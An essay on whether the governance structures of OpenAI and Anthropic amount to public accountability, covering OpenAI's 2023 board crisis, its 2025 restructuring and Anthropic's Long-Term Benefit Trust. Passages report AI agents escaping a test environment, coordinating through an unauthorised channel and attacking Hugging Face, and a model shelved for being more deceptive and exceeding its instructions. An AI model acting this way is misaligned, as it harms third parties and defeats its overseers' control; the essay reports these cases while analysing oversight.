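# Can the corporate governance of frontier AI companies substitute for public accountability?

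## Public accountability and OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who directs a company, whose interests the directors must serve and who can replace them. In most companies the stockholders elect the directors, who run the business for the stockholders' benefit. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They depart from the usual pattern by having legal structures whose stated purpose is to tie the business to a public mission. A nonprofit controls OpenAI's business, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of Anthropic's board. How far such structures can substitute for public accountability depends on what accountability involves.

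In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or superior. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only supplying information. Publishing documents for anyone to read therefore helps, but it is not accountability. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to act.

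Three questions apply to any arrangement: who can demand information, who judges, and who can impose consequences? In Bovens's account of democratic politics, voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to officials, and each answers to the one before. This raises a fourth question, which is whether the public can choose or remove the people who demand information, judge and impose consequences. A board can hold a chief executive to account in Bovens's full sense even if the public cannot choose or remove its members.

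### Duties to a mission, and who can enforce them

A nonprofit corporation has no owners, and its directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to serve its mission rather than themselves. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in 2026 that this duty includes care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of the board's work. Lawyers suing OpenAI were paying him $1,500 an hour, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian local news site, but on these points he was describing ordinary nonprofit law. Because a nonprofit has no stockholders, the state attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing the directors' duties, and can demand a charity's records and sue its directors. Members of the public generally lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court.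 OpenAI's nonprofit is overseen by the elected attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public benefit named in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. This duty is easy to meet, because any informed and disinterested decision that some person of sound judgement could approve satisfies it. Directors owe no duty to the people outside the company who stand to benefit. The company must give its stockholders a statement of its progress at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

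Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million of stock. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May 2026 (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In an unlisted company of that size, plaintiffs would need about $17 billion of stock. A stock listing would cut the threshold to $2 million, so far more investors could sue, but people who own no stock still could not. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's business, which had a different form in 2023, became one in October 2025.

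### OpenAI's structure from 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its charter, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so OpenAI (2019) announced a capped-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. According to *Non-profit motives*, a later rule change let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that would double it about every four years.

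The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, which had large financial consequences because Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology.

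Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no vote on its board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the relationship in 2026 in court testimony covered by Piedmont Exedra. Microsoft invested a total of $13 billion in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and built OpenAI's supercomputers. In return, it got a licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, the right to place 20 Microsoft employees inside OpenAI, and the right to take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology. GeekWire reported from the same hearing that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion.

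Six people sat on OpenAI's board in November 2023. Three worked for the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Outsiders had outnumbered employees by five to three in 2019, but the two groups were now equal, so the outsiders needed one insider's vote to dismiss anyone. With that vote they could demand explanations from Altman, judge his answers and remove him, and no investor could overrule them. The directors also chose their fellow directors, and the public had no say in the choice.

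### From dismissal to return, 17 to 21 November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. OpenAI (2023) said the board dismissed him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in its responsibilities. The directors gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and removed Brockman as chairman but asked him to stay in his job. Brockman resigned within hours (Fortune, 2023).

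Over the weekend the investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, tried to arrange Altman's return. On Sunday he appeared at OpenAI's headquarters. The directors turned him down and replaced Murati, two days into the post, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. The same day, Microsoft committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary.

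By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) has the most detailed account of that day. Sutskever publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal and signed the letter, which left three directors against almost the whole company. Venture investors were exploring legal action, and one told reporters that it might come the next day but did not specify its form. Customers were approaching the rivals Anthropic and Cohere, and the head of Salesforce offered to match the salaries of OpenAI's researchers. Nadella said that he would back Altman at OpenAI or Microsoft, and that he wanted "some governance changes" because Microsoft had not been "in the loop" (Fortune, 2023).

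The employees also had money at stake. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that a sale of staff shares, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, had been weeks from completion and was now in doubt. Thrive's group planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. If all of it had come from the 770 employees, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each, though other investors could sell too. Most of the people who signed the letter therefore probably stood to lose a good deal if the company collapsed, and had a job offer if it did. The letter does not show how much this influenced them compared with loyalty to Altman or anger at an unexplained decision.

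The board gave way late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was back on track at the same price. In his message to staff about the new board, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

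### The law firm's review and the 2026 testimony

Altman's return came with the promise of an independent review. In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the previous board, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They thought the board's public statement was accurate and its decision was within its broad discretion. But they also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. The lawyers concluded that Altman's conduct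 "did not mandate removal". The new board declared full confidence in him and restored his seat as a director.

Neither proceeding fully met Bovens's definition of accountability. The old directors judged Altman before hearing his explanation of the charges. The reviewers heard from both sides, but the two directors who commissioned the review had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. OpenAI also did not release the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot compare the summary with the evidence.

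Some of that evidence came out in the spring of 2026, when a federal court in Oakland heard a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor. Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. The Oakland Review of Books' *The billionaires’ duel at the courthouse* (2026) recounts that his claims failed because he had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether the directors had been right about Altman.

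Toner testified that no single event had caused the dismissal. Ortutay and O'Brien quote her as describing a "pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". In recorded testimony covered in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Altman attributed the trouble to "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board." A competitor's lawsuit is not a neutral setting, but Toner had given much the same account two years before she testified, in an interview reported by Fortune (2024).

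The testimony is more useful on how the directors got their information. Sutskever had written them a report that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". It was 52 pages long, and he had spent a year collecting the material, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had also discussed Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time". Toner had said in the 2024 interview that Altman could offer an innocuous-sounding explanation whenever directors raised a concern. The board had the right to question its chief executive, but much of the information it relied on came from people who worked for him and had decided to speak. Without them, it is hard to see how the outside directors would have made their case.

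In his report, Sutskever also blamed Altman for an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI, which seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the cause. Both can be true if the directors worried that they would not hear about a safety problem, rather than having found one. Toner wrote roughly this after stepping down. Fortune (2023) quoted her as saying that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors were not trying to slow its work.

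Nadella testified about how OpenAI's new directors were chosen. While Altman's return was under discussion, Altman and others at OpenAI asked Nadella about possible directors. He objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI, and neither joined. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who became a director in March 2024. Nadella pointed out that the board could have ignored him, and nothing in GeekWire's account contradicts this. But Altman, who was under scrutiny, and Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's largest investor, were discussing who should oversee Altman and protect a mission that might cost Microsoft money.

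### Whether the structure or the directors failed

Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI's self-governance could be a model for others. They now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments had to regulate AI. They stood by their decision to dismiss Altman. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that they cited his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as further evidence. Taylor's board replied that it also thought AI needed effective regulation.

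Other observers blamed the directors. MacLellan (2023), writing in Fortune while the outcome was still open, said the board seemed to be "massively bungling" the firing of a chief executive. WilmerHale's findings about haste and lack of notice support that view, as do the staff's complaints in their letter about how the directors had acted. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from board members about their reasons, and Courthouse News quoted him as saying, "it was amateur city, as far as I was concerned". The directors had 52 pages of reasons but published only one sentence of explanation. They had also named two interim chief executives by Sunday night. A board that had given examples, heard Altman out and lined up a successor whom the staff respected might have kept enough of the company on its side.

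More preparation might have helped the board, but it also carried risks. By Toner's account, Altman was already trying to push her off the board that autumn over a paper she had co-written, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman disputes the directors' picture of him. If she is right, the outside directors could have lost the fourth vote or one of their own members during a long inquiry. Warning Microsoft would have alerted the party with the most money at risk. And a board that has to win over its largest investor before it can dismiss anyone has lost the independence that the 2019 structure was supposed to provide.

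The profit reading also has a weakness, because November 2023 was not a clean contest between mission and profit. The directors were dismissing a chief executive they no longer believed, not blocking a product or turning down revenue, and many of those who opposed them may have had reasons unrelated to money. The episode therefore leaves open whether the board would have done better or worse at stopping a profitable product launch. It might have done worse, since it could not enforce even a personnel decision, but employees who had come to OpenAI for its mission might have rallied to directors who named a specific danger.

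The crisis shows the difference between the legal power to dismiss a chief executive and the practical power to make the dismissal last. The directors had the legal power. No court reversed their decision, no investor voted it down, and four months later WilmerHale accepted that they had been entitled to make it. They reversed it themselves because they could not run OpenAI without its staff. Sutskever said he changed his mind because he feared that the company would be destroyed, and he called his support for reinstatement "a Hail Mary". The purple boxes bound investors to accept losses on money they had already put in, but did not oblige anyone to invest again or any employee to come to work. Microsoft held a licence to the technology, ran the computers, and could offer jobs to the whole staff.

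Poor execution seems to explain only part of the board's defeat. It accounts for the speed and near-unanimity of the staff revolt. But the revolt could decide the outcome because the board did not control the staff, the money or the computing power, and a better press statement would not have changed that. An ordinary board that dismisses a chief executive usually has the main investors' support, because they elected it. OpenAI's founders had deliberately kept investors from electing the board, and had given it no comparable source of support.

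The board's legal power still gave it some bargaining leverage. Altman and Brockman had to return without their board seats, D'Angelo kept his, and there was a review that Altman might have preferred to avoid. Altman was back on the board in less than four months. OpenAI's employees and its largest investor imposed the consequences that lasted, and the public had chosen neither them nor the directors they defeated. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, the elected officials with authority over the nonprofit, played their main role later, when OpenAI set out to replace its governance structure.

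## OpenAI's restructuring and the attorneys general's conditions, 2024 to 2026

Ten months after the board crisis, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would become a more traditional for-profit business the following year (Fortune, 2024). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, before the company had publicly confirmed the change. OpenAI published its plan on 27 December.

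OpenAI (2024) said it wanted to restructure mainly to raise money. In 2019 its leaders had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. Five years later, major companies were putting hundreds of billions into AI, and investors at that scale wanted ordinary stock. OpenAI also said its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. Under the plan, OpenAI's business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and control its own operations. The nonprofit would exchange its control for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

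Some of the opposition came from competitors. Musk had sued in August 2024, and Meta asked California's attorney general to block the conversion, according to The News International. Other critics had less to gain. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit would leave the business free to become a "normal company". Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, put the central legal argument to the attorneys general in 2025. The campaign argued that control over AGI was so important to the nonprofit's charitable purpose that giving it up would breach the directors' fiduciary duty. If so, a fair price for the shares would not have cured the breach.

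The plan would also have weakened public enforcement, because the attorneys general would have had almost no power over OpenAI's business through a charity that did not control it.

On 5 May 2025 the company reversed course and kept the nonprofit in control. Taylor, the board's chair, wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2025) that the decision followed talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Both sides agree that the attorneys general influenced the outcome, but neither account describes what they told the company in private.

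OpenAI still planned to turn the business into a PBC and remove the caps on investors' profits. Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not in a field with many. Not For Private Gain objected that the new company's directors would no longer have a primary duty to the mission. The October 2025 deal met that objection only for safety and security decisions.

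### Control through the Class N share

When the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's at roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

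The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, called Class N, rather than through its 26% stake, which the other stockholders could outvote by almost three to one. The nonprofit's earlier control didn't depend on its stake either, which press reports in 2023 put at about 2%. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, its board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N stock or, with limited exceptions, create other stock that votes on directors.

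The Foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board, as Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out with her co-author Orson Aguilar. (Anthropic uses the same letter for something quite different: its Class N stock has no vote.)

Other stockholders also have some power over the board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that a two-thirds vote of the shares can remove directors, though the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carried one vote and the Foundation voted against a removal, the other stockholders would have needed about 90% of the remaining shares at closing to pass it, which they could not have reached without Microsoft. If the removal passed, the Foundation would appoint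 the replacements.

A bigger weakness is that the memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give up the Class N stock. The protection against outside investors is strong, but it depends on who sits on that board and what they want.

### What California and Delaware required

California signed its memorandum on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. The two documents contain largely the same conditions, which Not For Private Gain counts as 20 concessions.

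The most important condition is that OpenAI Group's charter must require its board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. An ordinary PBC's directors would balance the two. The condition does not cover everything the company does, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the omission of lobbying, for example. Much depends on how the directors classify a decision. Pricing is a commercial matter and releasing a model with a known hazard is a safety matter, but a decision to shorten testing to launch before a competitor could be presented as either. Bracy and Aguilar note that the charter does not define "safety and security issues".

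The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and OpenAI Group must give it a contractual right of approval. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI (2025) had already described the committee in February of that year as able to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The states made this power harder to remove by requiring the Foundation to notify California before any material change to it. But an unpublished board resolution from September 2024 sets out the committee's full authority, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the committee may approve or block.

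The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, must sit only on the Foundation's board. He can attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, at least one more director had to sit only on the Foundation's board.

The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware gets notice of all of these except a headquarters move. Bonta's office can demand material information about the proposals and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. It cannot veto them, so it has three weeks to study a proposal and, if necessary, go to court. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee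 twice a year.

The memorandum sets no fines for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and California's attorney general reserves all other rights, including the power to sue the Foundation's directors. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could act if the Foundation kept directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee released a dangerous model for commercial reasons. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Such a case would still be hard to win, because the state would have to show the directors' reasons for a decision they made in private.

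### The committee's first year

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally requested model delays, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said the company had not pushed back. The dates and reasons for the delays are not public, so it isn't clear how much money they cost or whether they came before the restructuring.

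The power to stop a release could not have prevented the failure that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, because it happened during testing, before any release. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel, and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. The committee's remit includes model development, so it could have reviewed the testing arrangements, but the public does not know whether anyone had told it about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

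A committee of part-time directors needs staff to find such problems. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to provide the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time on overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". If he sees the Foundation's work that way, the lack of oversight staff may be deliberate.

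### Two boards with mostly the same members

When OpenAI restructured, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. In July 2026, two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). On 9 September, Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on AI safety in government. The Foundation expects him to strengthen the committee's work.

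Critics who published an *OpenAI Report Card* in October 2026 say that two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Kolter and Christiano, have no seat on the company's board. They accept that Christiano's appointment met the condition about six weeks before the deadline, but say that it didn't fulfil the condition's intent. OpenAI had originally said that an existing director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, which would have cut the number of people on both boards from seven to six. Because it recruited new directors instead, the number rose to nine, which supports the critics' view.

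The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's main power. Removing a director of OpenAI Group takes a majority vote of the Foundation's board, and nine of the eleven voters would be judging themselves or their colleagues. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The argument has some force on safety and security, where directors must put the mission first on either board. On other matters, the same people must be loyal to the mission as Foundation directors, but must weigh stockholders' profits alongside other interests as directors of OpenAI Group. The annual training required by the memorandum can remind them of the difference, but the conflict remains.

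The report card also objects to directors' outside investments. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. OpenAI counts D'Angelo as an independent director. The memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent but lets the board decide which ones qualify.

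The charge that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is weaker. The memorandum protects the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no change to the mission since the restructuring. The report card also criticizes OpenAI for dismantling safety teams since then, but the four closures it describes took place over roughly two years.

Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance with the conditions in September 2026, before Christiano's appointment. It rated OpenAI compliant on five of the 20 and only "presumed" compliant on eight, mostly because no public evidence contradicted compliance. It found possible breaches of three, which concern the mission-only rule, the Foundation's resources and the independence of directors. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. One of these was the first annual public report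 on the mission, which had not appeared. The attorneys general may know much more from their meetings, but the public cannot check most of what OpenAI promised.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had done badly in alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

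OpenAI gave up a planned product, which is the kind of decision its structure is supposed to make possible, but it is not publicly established who made the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes it to the company, and an executive gave the public explanation. If the committee ordered it, this would be the clearest case yet of the nonprofit overruling a commercial plan. If managers decided by themselves, it would show their restraint but would be little evidence of whether the nonprofit could have stopped managers who wanted to go ahead.

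Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. The objection would apply even if the committee had been in charge, because the public does not choose the committee either.

### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Because Elon Musk sued too late, his lawsuit produced no ruling on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. In May 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that he had missed the deadline, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

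The verdict also did not endorse the restructuring. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, had said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal. The jury's finding was about timing, so it neither supports nor refutes his claim. However, Kolter and Taylor did testify publicly under oath at the trial. Most of what outsiders know about how the committee has used its powers comes from a competitor's failed lawsuit, because the meetings that the memorandum provides for are private.

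### Is the nonprofit's control illusory?

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the deal closed. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, he said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, and compared the nonprofit to a corporate foundation that serves its parent company. Public Citizen had already argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023.

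Taken literally, Weissman's claim is too strong. The old board did dismiss Altman, though it could not make the dismissal last, and Kolter later testified to two formal requests for delay. But those requests met no resistance, so they are only a mild test. There is no public record of the Foundation blocking something that OpenAI Group's managers badly wanted, and because the two boards share nine directors, it is hard to see who would press for it to do so.

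Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no more say than any minority stockholder. This is compatible with much of Weissman's criticism, because the group was comparing the deal with a worse proposal, while he was asking whether the nonprofit was independent. The group also thought the restructuring went against OpenAI's charitable mission. The nonprofit lost its claim to all profits above the caps, its day-to-day control of the business, and the right to keep AGI out of Microsoft's licence. An expert panel must now verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI, and Microsoft keeps some commercial rights through 2032 even after the panel has verified it.

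OpenAI argues that a mission without money achieves little. The new structure lets the company raise capital on ordinary terms and gives the Foundation a stake that gains value as the company does. OpenAI calls the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The Foundation has far more to give away than before, but its wealth now depends on the share price of the company it is supposed to restrain. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant in particular could bias the committee towards speed, since it pays out only if the shares rise more than tenfold.

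The conditions seem more like an improvement than an empty gesture, because the powers exist and public officials can go to court over them. Whether the powers amount to control depends on whether nine people are willing to use them against a company they also direct.

### The four accountability questions

At OpenAI, Kolter and his committee can demand information, assess a model and stop its release, and the Foundation's board can remove the company's directors. The public doesn't choose any of these people, and although it is entitled to an annual report, it has no right to question anyone about it.

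The strongest outside check came from the two attorneys general. They can demand information from OpenAI and ask a court to rule on a breach and order a remedy. Most importantly, they got the company to keep a nonprofit in control after its board had planned to end that control. Their leverage was greatest before October 2025, because OpenAI still needed them not to object. Since then they have had to find and prove a breach. Bracy and Aguilar say that the office of California Attorney General Bonta confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI in response to their records request, and the report card cites another California investigation, into the Hugging Face attack.

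Voters in California and Delaware can remove their attorneys general, but people elsewhere cannot, although OpenAI's mission concerns all of humanity. Those voters may also want things from OpenAI besides safety. California's memorandum opens with the jobs, offices and tax revenue that the company brings to the state, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters there.

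## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before and after the 2026 stock listing

Anthropic's founders designed its structure from scratch, whereas OpenAI had to adapt the charity it started with. Because Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, no attorney general could set conditions for its stock listing, as those of California and Delaware did for OpenAI's restructuring. The main check on Anthropic's managers is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust). It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board.

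### The 2023 design

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it argued that being a public benefit corporation (PBC) was not enough. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a PBC's directors, so the directors still have a strong incentive to put profits first. Anthropic expected AI to bring unusually large harms and benefits to people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain with it. It created the Trust as "a different kind of stockholder" that would choose directors with those people in mind.

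The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic said the Trust would elect a majority within four years, however much the company raised. The delay gave the company time to correct an experimental design before the Trust had full power.

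Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms and can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, though the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality.

Anthropic must also give the trustees advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops, lists transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares among them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as also able to block important decisions. The 2023 descriptions mention only notice, so any blocking would have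 to come from the directors the Trust elects.

The design also included a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained seats, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the Trust could act against stockholders' wishes.

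### A majority that lasted less than two months

The Trust was slow to use its power to elect directors. An earlier version of the Trust, written into Anthropic's investment documents in 2021, was due to elect its first director in 2023. Jay Kreps, a technology executive who held one of the board seats the Trust fills, left in May 2026 after two years, so he must have joined in about 2024.

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026. On 14 April, it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to the list of directors that loops compiled, he joined Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell, filling the Trust's four seats. Anthropic had met its four-year deadline, but the Trust's directors outnumbered the others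 for less than two months before Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October.

By October 2026, the only trustee left from 2023 was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. (Paul Christiano, who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, was another of the original five.) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed three other trustees that October: Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth position was vacant. The list did not include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, although Anthropic (2026) had announced in January that he had become a trustee.

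None of the four came from AI safety research, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the expertise trustees should have. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such trustees may be well placed to pick competent directors, but they would probably find it harder to challenge the company's judgement that a model is safe.

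### Who votes after the listing

Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on 19 November. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock:

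| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | The seven co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
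| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

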